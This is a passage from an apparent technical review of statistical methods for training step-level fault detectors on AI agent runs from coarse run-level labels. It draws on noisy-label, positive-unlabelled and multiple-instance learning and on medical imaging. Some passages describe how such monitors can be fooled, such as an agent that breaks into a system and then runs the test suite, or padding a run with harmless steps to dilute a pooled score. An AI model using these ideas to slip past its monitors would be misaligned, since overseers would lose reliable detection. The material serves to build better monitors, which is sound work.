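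When w is small, the slope is too shallow to separate good detectors from perfect ones. At a witness rate of 1%, a perfect detector has an AUROC of 0.505 on copied labels, and one with a true AUROC of 0.9 has 0.504. Even with 100,000 independent steps of each label, chance shifts an AUROC near 0.5 by about 0.0013, which is more than the 0.001 difference between the two detectors.

A model that relies on a shortcut can easily score higher than both on copied labels. Suppose web requests make up 5% of the harmless steps in faulty runs and 1% of the steps in clean runs. A model that marks every web request and nothing else has an AUROC of 0.520 on copied labels. Its true AUROC within faulty runs is 0.475, slightly worse than guessing. A developer who selects models on copied labels would still prefer it to the perfect detector.

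Menon and colleagues tested the theory by flipping labels at random in standard data sets. With 20% of positive and 40% of negative labels flipped, the shortfall from a perfect AUROC rose from 0.92% to 1.17% on handwritten digits and from 2.49% to 4.91% on spam email. These losses are small, but the noise was much milder than in label copying. With equal classes, those flip rates would give a slope of 0.42, compared with 0.01 for copied labels at a witness rate of 1%.

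### Correcting the loss

Some developers need a probability or a fixed threshold as well as a ranking. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) changes the loss so that its average over the random label errors equals the loss on the true labels. To use it, the developer must know how often each of the two true labels is flipped. In label copying, a faulty step is never labeled "clean", and a harmless step is labeled "faulty" with probability (1 − w)/(2 − w), where w is the witness rate. At a witness rate of 1%, this probability is 0.4975.

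With these rates, a step labelled "faulty" keeps its ordinary loss. For a step labelled "clean", the corrected loss is

(2 − w) × (loss if the label were "clean") − (1 − w) × (loss if the label were "faulty").

The weights are 1.99 and 0.99. For every step from a clean run, the faulty runs contribute 0.99 harmless steps labeled "faulty", and the negative term cancels their effect on average. Natarajan and colleagues also prove that a developer can leave the loss unchanged and move the threshold instead, in this case from 0.5 to about 0.75.

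Both versions minimise the ordinary error rate in the training pool, where only 1 step in 200 is faulty, so a classifier that marks no step as faulty does well. If faulty and harmless steps should count equally, the formula in *Learning from Label Proportions* (2020) gives much larger weights. It multiplies the loss on a step labelled "faulty" by 100. For a step labelled "clean", it subtracts 99 times the loss for the opposite label from the ordinary loss.

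The corrected loss is still right on average, but it is now a small difference between two large numbers that vary from sample to sample. If the loss on single steps has a standard deviation of 1, estimating the corrected loss to within about 0.1 takes roughly two million independent steps of each label. With true labels, it would take about 200 of each. The number of steps needed grows with 1/w², where w is the witness rate, so a rate ten times lower requires a hundred times as many steps.

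Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, extend the corrected loss to neural networks with many classes and compare it with a correction of the predictions. If the network estimates a probability p that a step is faulty, this forward correction computes the probability of a copied "faulty" label as

p + 0.4975(1 − p).

The ordinary loss then compares this figure with the copied label, with no negative terms. In the experiments, the forward correction worked better than correcting the loss. The weak point was the estimate of the flip rates.

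Both corrections assume that every harmless step has the same chance of a wrong label. In the internet example, the chance is 83% for a web request and about 50% for most other harmless steps. After the forward correction, the network assigns a probability of 0.67 to web requests and 0.60 to the true sign with r = 300. The correction has moved the threshold, but web requests still rank above the true sign.

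### Treating faulty runs as unlabelled

A developer can also ignore the copied "faulty" labels and treat the steps of faulty runs as unlabelled. Positive-unlabelled learning was designed for data in which some examples are known to be positive and the rest could be positive or negative. Here the classes are swapped, because the known examples are the harmless steps of clean runs.

The average loss on the steps of faulty runs can then be written without any fine labels:

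(1 − w)A + [B − (1 − w)C].

A is the average loss on clean-run steps when the target is "harmless". B is the average loss on faulty-run steps when the target is "faulty", and C is the average loss on clean-run steps with that same "faulty" target. B includes the harmless steps of faulty runs, and subtracting (1 − w)C removes their share. The bracket therefore equals w times the average loss on the truly faulty steps.

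The true value of the bracket can't be negative, but a flexible network can make the estimate negative by memorising the training examples. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, using 100 labelled and 59,900 unlabelled handwritten digits. The training loss fell below zero while the loss on new digits rose. Replacing the bracket's estimate with zero whenever it was negative prevented the overfitting on all four data sets they used.

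In those data sets the known class made up 40% to 50% of the mixture, whereas here it makes up 99%. If the loss on a step lies between 0 and 1, the bracketed term can't exceed 0.01. With 10,000 steps from each kind of run, its sampling error is on the order of 0.02, so the part of the loss that concerns actual faults is too small to distinguish from noise.

Kiryo and colleagues also cite a condition under which positive-unlabelled learning is likely to beat training on correctly labelled examples of both classes. To meet it with the roles reversed and a witness rate of 1%, the developer needs about 40,000 steps from each kind of run for every faulty step an expert could have marked. The condition compares theoretical error bounds, so it is only a rough guide to how many coarse labels can replace one fine label.

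The method also needs w. When Kiryo and colleagues misstated the class share by up to 20%, the effect varied by data set, and on one image data set the largest overstatement gave the best result. That tolerance would not carry over to label copying, because stating the harmless share as 98% instead of 99% is an error of only about 1% but doubles the witness rate.

### Estimating the witness rate from the scores

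It is possible to estimate w without fine labels, but only under assumptions that the copied labels can't confirm. Menon and colleagues use the extremes of the learned scores, and Patrini and colleagues do much the same with what they call "perfect examples" of each class. A step that is certainly harmless has the lowest possible score, s = (1 − w)/(2 − w). Solving for w gives

w = (1 − 2s) / (1 − s).

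Estimating the witness rate w from the lowest score requires a kind of step that is never faulty, a model flexible enough to learn the true scores, and harmless steps that have the same distribution in both kinds of run. When w is small, the lowest score must also be very precise. A score of 0.4975 gives a witness rate of 1%, but 0.495 gives 2% and 0.5 gives zero.

Differences in setting between faulty and clean runs can make the estimate badly wrong. If one kind of harmless step is half as common in faulty runs as in clean ones, its score is 0.33 and the formula gives a witness rate of about 50%. Menon and colleagues suggest using the lowest 1% of scores instead of the minimum to reduce the influence of outliers, but that won't help if this kind of step makes up more than 1% of all steps.

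A few fine labels give a much more reliable estimate of w. If an expert checks 1,000 random steps from faulty runs and finds 10 faults, the 95% confidence interval for w is about 0.5% to 1.8%, provided the steps are independent. This estimate doesn't rely on harmless steps being the same in faulty and clean runs.

*Confident Learning* (2019) estimates flip rates and also looks for individual wrong labels. The method first scores every example with a model that was not trained on it. It then averages the "faulty" scores of the examples labeled faulty and the "harmless" scores of the examples labeled harmless. An example counts as truly faulty if its "faulty" score reaches the first average, and as truly harmless if its "harmless" score reaches the second. Counting how often these classes differ from the given labels gives the flip rates. The developer then removes the likely errors and trains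 again. The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class.

The method is usually applied where most labels are right, and it has found errors in well-known collections such as ImageNet and Amazon Reviews. Copied labels are much harder to correct. Suppose every fault is easy to recognise and all harmless steps look alike. At a witness rate of 1%, harmless steps have a "faulty" score of 0.4975, and they must stay below an average of 0.5025 to avoid being counted as faulty. With exact scores, the method sorts every step correctly. But if the scores have random errors with a standard deviation of just 0.01, about 31% of the harmless steps in faulty runs count as faulty, and the estimated witness rate is 39%.

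### Noise that depends on the step

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, study labels whose chance of being wrong varies between examples. If, for every example, that chance is below one half and doesn't depend on the true class, the best classifier on the noisy labels is also the best on clean ones. Copied labels don't meet this condition because they are wrong only for harmless steps.

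Their ranking result holds even when the two classes have different noise rates, but only if the noise is greatest for ambiguous examples and decreases towards the clear ones. An annotator who struggles with borderline cases makes errors of this kind. The internet example has the opposite pattern, since web requests are clearly harmless but are the most likely to be mislabelled.

Recent benchmarks go beyond uniform noise, but they mostly imitate annotators' mistakes. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) generates wrong labels from a model's predictions and uncertainty. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) covers ten data sets and six types of noise, some simulated with language models, and describes learning as easier when the noise depends only on the class. A correction method could do well on both benchmarks and still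 fail on copied labels, because those errors come from the run a step belongs to, not from how hard the step is to judge.

It is also hard to tell how much room for improvement remains. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) proposes a way to estimate the best achievable AUROC from probabilistic labels, even corrupted ones. The method does not cover arbitrary instance-dependent corruption, which would require additional information about how the errors arise.

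### Failures in runs marked clean

We have assumed so far that the run labels are correct. But a reviewer can overlook a fault, and software that extracts labels from radiology reports can miss a finding. Either mistake creates the opposite error, in which a faulty step is labeled "clean".

When failures are rare, a very low error rate among "clean" labels can still mean that a large share of the failures are mislabeled. Suppose 200 of a million runs are faulty and reviewers have found 100 of them. About 99.99% of the "clean" labels are correct, but half of the faulty runs are labeled "clean". If half of the million runs were faulty, the same error rate would leave only about 50 of the 500,000 faulty runs mislabeled.

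One labeling error also does more damage when there are few positive examples to outweigh it. If a perfect sign of failure appears once in each of 1,000 runs marked faulty and once in a run wrongly marked clean, a classifier that counts every step equally gives that sign a score of 0.999. With only three runs marked faulty and one wrongly marked clean, the score is 0.75. Wrongly marking a clean run as faulty matters less for label copying. Adding one such run to ten faulty ones lowers the witness rate from 1% to 0.91%, in a class where 99% of the steps were already harmless.

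Random errors in fine labels can be less damaging than this. Rathi and Radford (2026) report in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that filtering individual tokens out of training text can still work with imperfect labels, given enough computing power. But missed failures are not random if reviewers keep overlooking the same kind of fault.

The theorem on contaminated classes also applies to missed failures. If a share β of the steps in supposedly clean runs is faulty, the slope linking the two AUROCs falls from w to w − β. In the example with a million runs, 100 randomly chosen "clean" runs would contain 0.01 missed failures on average, so β would be negligible. But a developer who wants to teach the classifier that web requests are harmless will look for clean runs that resemble the faulty ones, and these are likely to include missed failures. If 50 of the 100 chosen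 runs are missed failures with the usual witness rate, the slope is halved. If all 100 are, the slope is zero and the labels contain no information about which steps are faulty.

A developer can in principle estimate β from the highest learned score, which falls below 1 when some faults are labelled "clean". But the highest score also stays below 1 if no feature is a certain sign of failure, so the developer has to read some of the runs to tell missed failures from failures that are hard to recognise.

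Failures that reviewers miss also distort testing. A classifier that flags 180 of the 200 faulty runs and raises 20 false alarms has a precision of 90%. If reviewers wrongly marked half of those 180 runs clean, its measured precision is only 45%, and the developer may reject it because it found failures the reviewers missed.

One remedy is to look for runs labeled clean that the classifier scores as faulty. With a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, this search would find 90 of the 100 missed failures, along with about 1,000 runs that really are clean. It is better for someone to read these runs and correct only the wrong labels than to delete them all, because deletion would also discard the clean runs that most resemble failures.

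## Controlled experiments that change only how fine the labels are

Researchers can measure how much coarse labels reduce a classifier's performance by starting with data that already has fine labels. They compute one label per bag from the fine labels, train one model on only the bag labels and another on the fine labels, and test both on new bags whose fine labels they know. Both models use the same examples, network and test, so apart from chance, any difference in results comes from the labels. Missed failures can't explain the difference because the bag labels are correct by construction.

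Bags built this way can be easier than real ones. In the protein test of Zankov and colleagues, both proteins in a pair were random strings of letters, and the researchers inserted the two decisive sequences into half of the 10,000 pairs. No harmless feature regularly appeared alongside those sequences, so the model had nothing to confuse with them. It labelled 99% of the test pairs correctly. In real agent runs, faults tend to occur with particular tasks, tools and permissions, and a model can mistake any of these for the fault.

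The make-up of the bags matters too. Shiku and colleagues labeled each bag with its most common class and varied the share of instances in that class. Their model classified single instances better when the share was between 60% and 100% than when it was at most 40%. An experiment with hidden labels therefore measures the loss in performance from coarse labels only for the witness rate, prevalence and background that the researchers chose.

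### Medical tokens learned from document labels

Rathi and Radford wanted to keep a language model from learning a dangerous subject by removing the relevant tokens from its training text. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in. They needed a classifier that scores every token, and token labels to train it.

Rathi and Radford made the token labels with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a language model's activations into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable theme. One Claude model described each feature, and another picked out the medical ones. After Rathi and Radford discarded features with unreliable descriptions, 600 remained. A token counted as medical if the activations of at least two of these features on it were four standard deviations above their average. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens on which at least one medical feature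 was active, repeating this until no more tokens qualified. This was meant to capture whole phrases such as "insert the catheter" instead of only the last word.

They then trained three versions of the same probe on top of a small language model that reads text in both directions. The first version learned from the token labels. For the other two, Claude Sonnet 4 labeled whole sentences or documents, and every token took the label of its sentence or document (label copying). The versions trained on coarse labels were only marginally worse than the first when tested against the autoencoder's token labels.

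The difference also stayed small when Rathi and Radford used each classifier to filter a large text collection and trained language models of up to 521 million parameters on what was left. A good filter leaves the model bad at predicting medical text but good at predicting other text. The coarse-label classifiers still worked, although they were slightly worse filters and scaled less well to larger models.

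This result can be reconciled with the earlier calculations, in which label copying at a witness rate of 1% left almost no signal, because the witness rate here was much higher. When Rathi and Radford ran a document classifier on their web text, it marked 18% of documents as medical, and the autoencoder labels marked about half of the tokens in those documents as medical. At a witness rate of 50%, a perfect token detector has an AUROC of up to 0.75 on copied labels, compared with 0.505 at 1%. If the number of examples needed grows with the inverse square of the witness rate, lowering the rate from 50% to 1% multiplies that number by 2,500. The probes learned from 8.2 million tokens, so the equivalent at 1% would be about 20 billion.

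Rathi and Radford had also balanced those 8.2 million tokens so that half were medical. The experiment therefore didn't test rare positives at all.

The document labels also differed in meaning from a failure label. Claude marked a document as medical only if it explicitly focused on medical science, not if it mentioned the subject in passing. By the token classifier's count, only about 23% of the web documents contained no medical token, so most of the documents labeled non-medical must have contained at least one. This breaks the standard assumption that a negative document contains no positive tokens. The equivalent for agent runs would be to label a run harmful only if harm is its main subject, so a run with two bad steps in a thousand would count as clean.

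The reference labels are also a problem. The autoencoder produced the token labels for both training and testing, while the coarse labels came from Claude's reading of the text. The comparison thus changed the labeller along with the resolution, and it favoured the classifier trained on labels from the same procedure as the test labels. Coarse labels may therefore do less harm than the experiment measured. But Rathi and Radford describe the token labels as noisy in systematic ways, and no person marked the test tokens, so a classifier could agree closely with the reference and share its mistakes. The filtering results aren't fully independent either, because the same procedure had cleaned the texts used to evaluate the language models.

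### Errors in the filter and errors in the labels

In a further experiment, Rathi and Radford started with their best token classifier, which disagreed with the autoencoder labels on 11% of tokens. They flipped some of its decisions at random, filtered the training text with the result and trained new language models. By their formula, flipping 10% of the decisions raises the total error rate from 11% to about 19%. Added errors damaged the filter most when the error rate was still low.

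These flips were made after the classifier was trained, so it couldn't average them out as it can with random errors in training labels. The experiment shows that filtering needs an accurate classifier, but not how accurate the training labels must be. Rathi and Radford found that a developer can partly make up for a poor classifier by lowering its threshold and removing more text. Larger models still learned the permitted subjects from the remaining text, although their predictions of ordinary text also got worse.

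They also tested training on labels from a weak model. They trained small probes on a 13-million-parameter language model, used them to label fresh text, and trained a probe on a 224-million-parameter model with those labels. For tokens, the stronger probe did better than the weak one that supplied its labels, but for documents it did consistently worse.

Rathi and Radford don't explain the contrast. One possible reason is that their data held 128,000 documents but millions of labelled tokens, and random errors are more likely to cancel out over more examples. The experiment concerns inaccurate labels rather than coarse ones, because token probes were trained on token labels and document probes on document labels. It suggests that developers may do better with cheap, imperfect labels on small units than with equally imperfect labels on whole documents.

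### Faulty steps in written solutions

Jia and colleagues' experiments come closer to the strict design. They started with PRM800K, a collection of about 40,000 mathematical solutions in which people had marked the first error. They selected 30,000 of these solutions, half of them with an error, and reduced each solution's marks to a single label. They trained the language model Qwen3-4B on these labels with several pooling functions, and another copy on all the step labels.

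Jia and colleagues tested the models on ProcessBench, a set of about 3,400 solutions in four subsets of differing difficulty, with first errors marked by people. Softmax-weighted pooling at a temperature of 0.2 reached an average first-error F1 of 64.3. It beat mean, attention and conjunctive pooling and came close to the model trained on full step labels. When they stopped treating the softmax weights as constants during training, the score fell to 62.5.

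They repeated the comparison outside mathematics, on solutions to questions from 14 fields including law, physics and health. They trained on about 67,000 solutions and tested on 8,360.

| Training labels | Faulty solutions with the first fault found | Clean solutions passed | First-error F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per solution | 75.6% | 33.1% | 46.0 |
| One per step | 77.1% | 36.4% | 49.5 |

Hiding the step labels lowered F1 by 3.4 points. A much larger weakness was that both models wrongly flagged about two thirds of the clean solutions, too many for either to serve as an alarm for rare failures. Finer labels barely reduced these false alarms.

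Faults weren't rare within the bags either. In the earlier example of a solution that goes wrong at step 5 of 8, the witness rate is 50%. If only one step in a thousand were bad, hiding the step labels could hurt the classifier much more.

Developers rarely have human judgements of whole solutions, but they can easily check final answers. In their main experiment, Jia and colleagues used 445,000 solutions labelled only by whether the final answer was right. With a 7-billion-parameter model, softmax-weighted pooling reached an average F1 of 40.2 on ProcessBench. The next best method trained without human step labels, PQM, scored 38.1. PQM learns to rank steps and needs an estimate of where the first error is, which it gets from rollouts. With a 3-billion-parameter model, softmax-weighted pooling had a larger lead, scoring 37.6 against the runner-up's 30.9.

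The 2.1-point lead on the larger model is weak evidence. If about half the solutions in each subset contain an error, each average has a standard error of a little over one point. The lead also came from the easier problems. The method found the first error in 51% of faulty solutions on GSM8K, a set of school problems, but in 11% on Omni-MATH, a set of competition problems, where its F1 of 19.9 was below PQM's 24.5.

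The two experiments used different base models and solutions as well as different labels, so the drop in average F1 from 64.3 to 40.2 can't be attributed to the labels alone. Labels based on final answers can be wrong, because a solution can reach the right answer through a wrong step. Jia and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels separately by replacing a fifth of the correct PRM800K solutions with faulty ones that kept the label "correct". The average F1 fell only from 64.3 to 62.0.

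That robustness depends on how common faults were in the training set, which still had 15,000 faulty solutions labeled correctly and only 3,000 labeled incorrectly. Missed failures matter far more when failures are rare, as in the earlier example where reviewers overlooked half of them.

On the final-answer data, max pooling led to the collapse described earlier. After training, the model's scores on faulty solutions stayed near zero at every prefix except the last, where they rose sharply, so the model had become an outcome-based scorer. During training, its first-error F1 on one ProcessBench subset improved and then collapsed. Someone with step labels could have stopped training at the peak, but the bag loss alone would have given no reason to stop.

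Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their method still performs worse than process reward models trained on human step labels. The near tie on PRM800K therefore holds for one base model and one data set, and doesn't show that step labels are redundant in general.

### Models that learn from what is missing

A model can also break the standard assumption without anyone noticing. In *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning*, Raff and Holt (2023) borrowed the unit test from software engineering, where a short program checks that code behaves as it should. They built artificial bags with two signals. One was the true positive instance, which they made slightly harder to detect. The other was an easy signal that a valid model should be unable to use, such as a harmless item that appears only in negative bags.

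A model that learns the easy signal labels a bag positive unless it contains the harmless item. This is wrong under the standard assumption, because a clean instance can't cancel a faulty one. Raff and Holt changed the easy signal in the test data without changing the correct labels. A model failed if its AUROC was above 0.5 on bags built like the training bags but below 0.5, worse than random guessing, on the changed ones.

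All five popular deep-learning designs examined, including attention pooling, failed at least one test. In these designs the final classifier receives a combined description of the whole bag, and nothing prevents it from using the absence of something as evidence. Two less common designs passed the test of the standard assumption: mi-Net, which uses max pooling, and CausalMIL, which infers a label for every instance.

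Suppose that every clean agent run in the training data ends with a test suite and no faulty run does. A model that learns to flag runs without a test suite will do well in the laboratory. After deployment, it will miss an agent that breaks into a system and then runs the tests. Raff and Holt point to a similar attack on antivirus software, in which attackers add harmless content to a malicious file until the scanner accepts it. The attack has worked on commercial products.

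Softmax-weighted pooling has a milder form of this weakness at high temperatures. If the faulty step in a run of ten scores 1 and the others score 0, the bag score at a temperature of 1 is 0.23. Adding ninety more steps that score 0 lowers it to 0.03. At a temperature of 0.1, the bag score stays above 0.99 even with the added steps. The faulty step still scores 1 in each case, so the padding hides the fault only from someone who relies on the bag score.

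Raff and Holt warn that passing a test doesn't guarantee that a model is sound. For example, max pooling passed their test in mi-Net but collapsed in the experiment of Jia and colleagues. A max-pooling model can't treat harmless steps as evidence that nothing failed, but it can still ignore all but one of the faulty steps. Later work has relied more on proofs, such as Jang and Kwon's 2024 results on which designs can learn instance labels. A proof about a design doesn't show what a particular trained network has learned, so such tests remain useful.

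### Fine labels for tuning and testing

Jia and colleagues trained their main models without step labels, but they used step labels to choose the temperature. They tried 20 values between 0.1 and 2 and kept the one with the highest first-error F1 on the MATH subset of ProcessBench, which has about 1,000 solutions marked by humans. They explain that they couldn't use held-out training data for this because it had only final-answer labels.

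Jia and colleagues used the same subset to set thresholds for PQM and two other rival methods, whose scores need one. The comparison was reasonably fair, but none of these results shows how well a developer would do without any step labels. Without the MATH subset, softmax-weighted pooling averages an F1 of 37.3 on the other three subsets and PQM averages 36.2, so the lead over PQM shrinks by about half.

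The best temperature also varied widely, from 1 for the final-answer data to 0.2 for PRM800K and 0.03 for the questions from 14 fields, so a developer can't rely on a value copied from someone else's experiment.

Bag labels are a poor substitute for step labels for such choices. Jia and colleagues also used their 7-billion-parameter models to pick the best of 8, 32 or 64 candidate solutions to a problem, a task that needs only one score per solution. The table compares the results on the two tasks, each averaged over several tests.

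| Method | First-error F1 | Accuracy of the chosen answers |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax-weighted pooling | 40.2 | 55.2% |
| PQM | 38.1 | 52.0% |
| ImplicitPRM | 32.5 | 49.6% |
| OmegaPRM | 30.8 | 46.1% |
| SCAN | 29.1 | 54.2% |
| MathShepherd | 27.8 | 53.8% |

Softmax-weighted pooling was best both at finding the first error and at choosing answers, but the two methods that were worst at finding the first error came second and third at choosing answers. A developer choosing among the five older methods by their performance on whole solutions would have picked SCAN, which was nine points worse than PQM at locating errors.

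Research on images had run into the problem of hidden tuning some years earlier. In weakly supervised object localisation, a model learns from labels such as "this picture contains a bird" and then has to mark where the bird is. Class activation mapping (CAM), a standard method since 2016, highlights the regions that contributed most to the predicted label. CAM often marks only the most distinctive part of an object, such as the bird's head, so many later methods hid parts of the picture during training to make the model use the rest. The papers introducing these methods generally reported better results than CAM.

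In *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, Choe and colleagues (2020) pointed out that researchers had been using marked object locations to choose the settings for such methods. They gave every method 30 random trials to find good settings. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reprints the results, averaged over three image collections and three network architectures. CAM scored 61.2, and the five later methods scored between 59.2 and 60.9. Some of the later methods still beat CAM on particular combinations of image collection and architecture, but their reported improvements over CAM did not hold on average.

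Results also varied widely with the settings, and CAM was among the more stable methods. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), an extended version of the study, recommends plain CAM when no marked locations are available. By the same reasoning, a developer who has no fine labels for tuning a rare-failure classifier is safer with a method that has few sensitive settings than with one that has a better published score.

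Rathi and Radford also needed fine labels to set their classifiers' thresholds. For their main results, they chose each threshold to maximize F1 on held-out labelled text. The earlier calculations showed that copied labels would have given a misleading threshold.

So fine labels may be unnecessary for training but still necessary for tuning and testing. In the experiment on 14 fields, Jia and colleagues chose the temperature using 8,401 solutions with step labels. A developer with those labels could also train on them, so a comparison between coarse and fine labels should include a model trained on them alone. Jia and colleagues don't report how well such a model does.

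Testing needs fewer fine labels than training, but a very small set can't show which of two similar models is better. If a model finds the first fault in half of 100 faulty runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 40% to 60%. With 1,000 faulty runs, it narrows to about 47% to 53%. Tuning makes the problem worse, because the best of 20 settings on a small set scores best partly by luck. The developer therefore needs a second set of fine labels, not used for tuning, for the final test.

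Rare failures make both sets hard to assemble. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, an expert would have to read about a million randomly chosen runs to find 100 faulty ones. In practice, the developer will mark the faulty steps in runs that users, monitors or an earlier classifier have already flagged. A test on these runs measures how well a model locates the kinds of fault that people already know how to find, and the score may not indicate how well it locates failures that nobody has flagged.

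## Medical-imaging studies that check coarse-label training against experts' marks

Hospital data are less tidy than constructed bags. Tumours vary in size and lie beside scars, inflamed tissue and medical devices. In some collections, specialists have outlined the lesions by hand, so researchers can train a model on diagnoses alone and then compare the regions it highlights with the outlines.

### From a slide to a heatmap

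A digitised tissue slide is usually more than 50,000 pixels in both width and height, as Neto, Montezuma and colleagues (2024) note in *An interpretable machine learning system for colorectal cancer diagnosis from pathology slides*. A graphics processor can't handle such an image at once, so software works in stages. Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2026) used a typical sequence in *Ranking-Aware Multiple Instance Learning for Histopathology Slide Classification*. Their program separates tissue from blank glass by brightness, cuts the tissue into patches of 224 by 224 pixels, and discards any patch that is less than 5% tissue. A slide of 50,000 by 50,000 pixels fully covered in tissue would give about 50,000 patches.

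Next, a feature extractor turns each patch into an embedding, here a list of 2,048 numbers. The extractor is a neural network already trained on other images. It is frozen, meaning that training on the slides doesn't change it, so each patch has to pass through it only once. Attention pooling and a final classifier then turn the embeddings into one score for the slide. To draw a heatmap, the program colours each patch by its attention weight.

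Only these last two parts learn from the slide labels, so if the extractor gives a tumour patch and a harmless patch nearly the same numbers, more slide labels won't help to tell them apart. Kim and colleagues used an extractor trained on everyday photographs for all seven methods they compared. One of them, HIPT, normally relies on its own pretraining on tissue images. With the photographic extractor, its AUROC on Camelyon16 was 0.48, no better than guessing. Camelyon16 is a collection of lymph-node slides, and the task is to find breast cancer that has spread. The comparison shows how the pooling methods rank with a general-purpose extractor, and most of them could probably do better with one trained on tissue.

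### Training on diagnoses alone

*Clinical-grade computational pathology using weakly supervised deep learning on whole slide images* (2019) convinced many pathologists that slide labels could be enough. Campanella, Hanna and colleagues trained and tested a network on 44,732 slides from 15,187 patients, using only the reported diagnoses as labels. The network combined its patch scores by max pooling. They report AUROCs above 0.98 for prostate cancer, a common skin cancer, and breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes.

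Campanella and colleagues also trained a network on the pixel-level outlines in Camelyon16. It had an AUROC of 0.93 on test slides from that collection, but only 0.73 on breast cancer slides from their own hospital. *Deep learning in cancer genomics and histopathology* (Unger and Kather, 2024) reports that the study's multiple-instance model outperformed strongly supervised ones. The models differed in their training slides as well as their labels, since Camelyon16 has only 270 training slides, which came from other hospitals. The result shows that thousands of varied slides with diagnoses can train a better model than a few hundred with outlines, but not whether outlines on the same slides would have helped.

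When both kinds of label cover the same few slides, training on outlines works better than training on slide labels. Kim and colleagues trained on 216 Camelyon16 slides, 89 with cancer. Attention pooling with slide labels reached an average AUROC of 0.741, while a patch classifier trained on all the outlines reached 0.892. Some of that difference arose because they fine-tuned the feature extractor for the patch classifier but kept it frozen for attention pooling.

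The results with slide labels also varied widely. Over ten random splits of Camelyon16, the AUROC of attention pooling had a standard deviation of 0.146, so a run one standard deviation below average would score only about 0.60. On DigestPath2019, a collection of colon images on which all the methods did fairly well, attention pooling averaged 0.993 with a standard deviation of 0.003. Whether a few hundred slide labels are enough therefore depends heavily on the disease and the images.

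### Scan labels and image labels in head CT

In *Weakly Supervised Learning Significantly Reduces the Number of Labels Required*, Teneggi, Yi and Sulam (2022) compared coarse and finer labels on the same scans. The task was to detect bleeding inside the skull from head CT scans, each a stack of about 35 images. Neuroradiologists had labelled every image in a public collection of 21,784 scans. Teneggi and colleagues trained one network on about 602,000 image labels and another on 17,388 scan labels, which record only whether there is bleeding anywhere in the scan. Both networks had the same type of extractor and final classifier, and the second also had attention pooling.

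| Test collection | Scans | AUROC with image labels | AUROC with scan labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSNA (held-out part) | 4,348 | 0.961 | 0.960 |
| CQ500 | 436 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| CT-ICH | 75 | 0.924 | 0.954 |

Only the difference on CT-ICH was statistically significant, and that collection has 36 scans with bleeding. The test also favored the network trained on scan labels, because it had trained on exactly this task. The other network scored each scan by its highest-scoring image, so one false alarm among about 35 images was enough to flag a healthy scan.

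Teneggi and colleagues then tested whether the networks could find which images in a positive scan showed bleeding. For the network trained on scan labels, they selected every image with at least average attention. They also tried Shapley values, which measure how much an image changes the scan's score on average when it is added to different subsets of the other images. With either method, this network found about as many of the images with bleeding as the network trained on image labels. Both networks missed more when the bleeding appeared in only a few consecutive images.

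The positive scans, though, had about 12 bleeding images each, a witness rate of roughly 35%, so most bleeds were not small targets. At that rate, a positive scan label is quite informative about each image, as the earlier calculations for label copying would suggest.

The result also depended on the number of labels. With up to 10,000 labels each, the network trained on image labels was clearly better at finding the images with bleeding. Beyond that, the network trained on scan labels overtook it. But 10,000 scan labels cover about 350,000 images, while 10,000 image labels cover the equivalent of only about 290 scans. About 4,100 of those 10,000 scans would have contained bleeding. For a condition that occurs in 1 scan in 1,000, a hospital would have to label about four million scans to collect as many positive ones.

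Small lesions require even more training data. In *Needles in Haystacks*, Pawlowski, Bhooshan and colleagues (2019) varied how much of an image the decisive object filled, using handwritten digits and tissue images. Classifiers trained only on whole-image labels failed on new images when the object filled less than a certain fraction of the image. More training data lowered this limit, but the amount needed rose rapidly as the object shrank. The choice of pooling function also affected whether training worked for the smallest objects, but made little difference for larger ones. A head scan with bleeding in a third of its images is well above such a limit, while a slide with ten tumour patches among 2,000 is much closer to it.

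### Heatmaps compared with experts' outlines

Teneggi and colleagues also checked which part of each image the networks relied on, using Grad-CAM among other tools. Grad-CAM extends class activation mapping and works on a coarse grid. For their network and image size, each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, so the map can't sharply outline a very small bleed. Neither network was consistently better across the types of bleeding.

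That comparison included only images that both networks had correctly selected (1,162 in CQ500 and 130 in CT-ICH), so it left out bleeds that either network missed. Neither network was trained on outlines, so the test also doesn't measure how much outlines would have improved the maps.

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) ran a stricter test in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*. They compared seven saliency methods, which show the parts of an image that influenced a prediction, with regions that radiologists had outlined. Other radiologists outlined the same images to show how closely a person can match the reference. All seven methods did significantly worse than these radiologists. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven, but it fell furthest short of the radiologists on findings that were small or had complicated shapes, which are the ones a doctor would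 most need help finding.

Attention heatmaps can also mislead because the patch with the most attention can be evidence against cancer. Suppose a slide has two patches, and the classifier multiplies each patch's evidence for cancer by its attention weight and adds the results. The first patch has a weight of 0.6 and evidence of −1, and the second has a weight of 0.4 and evidence of +5. The total is 1.4, so the model classifies the slide as positive, but the heatmap is brightest on the first patch, which lowered the score. Shapley values avoid this particular mistake because they measure each patch's effect on the score.

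A few tumour patches may be enough for a confident diagnosis, so attention can also give little weight to most of a lesion, much as class activation maps often marked only a bird's head.

Kim and colleagues measured how often attention fell inside the outlined tumour on the positive test slides of Camelyon16. In each slide, they selected the patches with the highest attention, up to 5% of the number of tumour patches. They compared this selection with the outline using the Dice score, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. Even a perfect selection of this size would score only about 0.095. Attention pooling with slide labels scored 0.056, which implies that about 59% of the selected patches were inside the outlined tumour.

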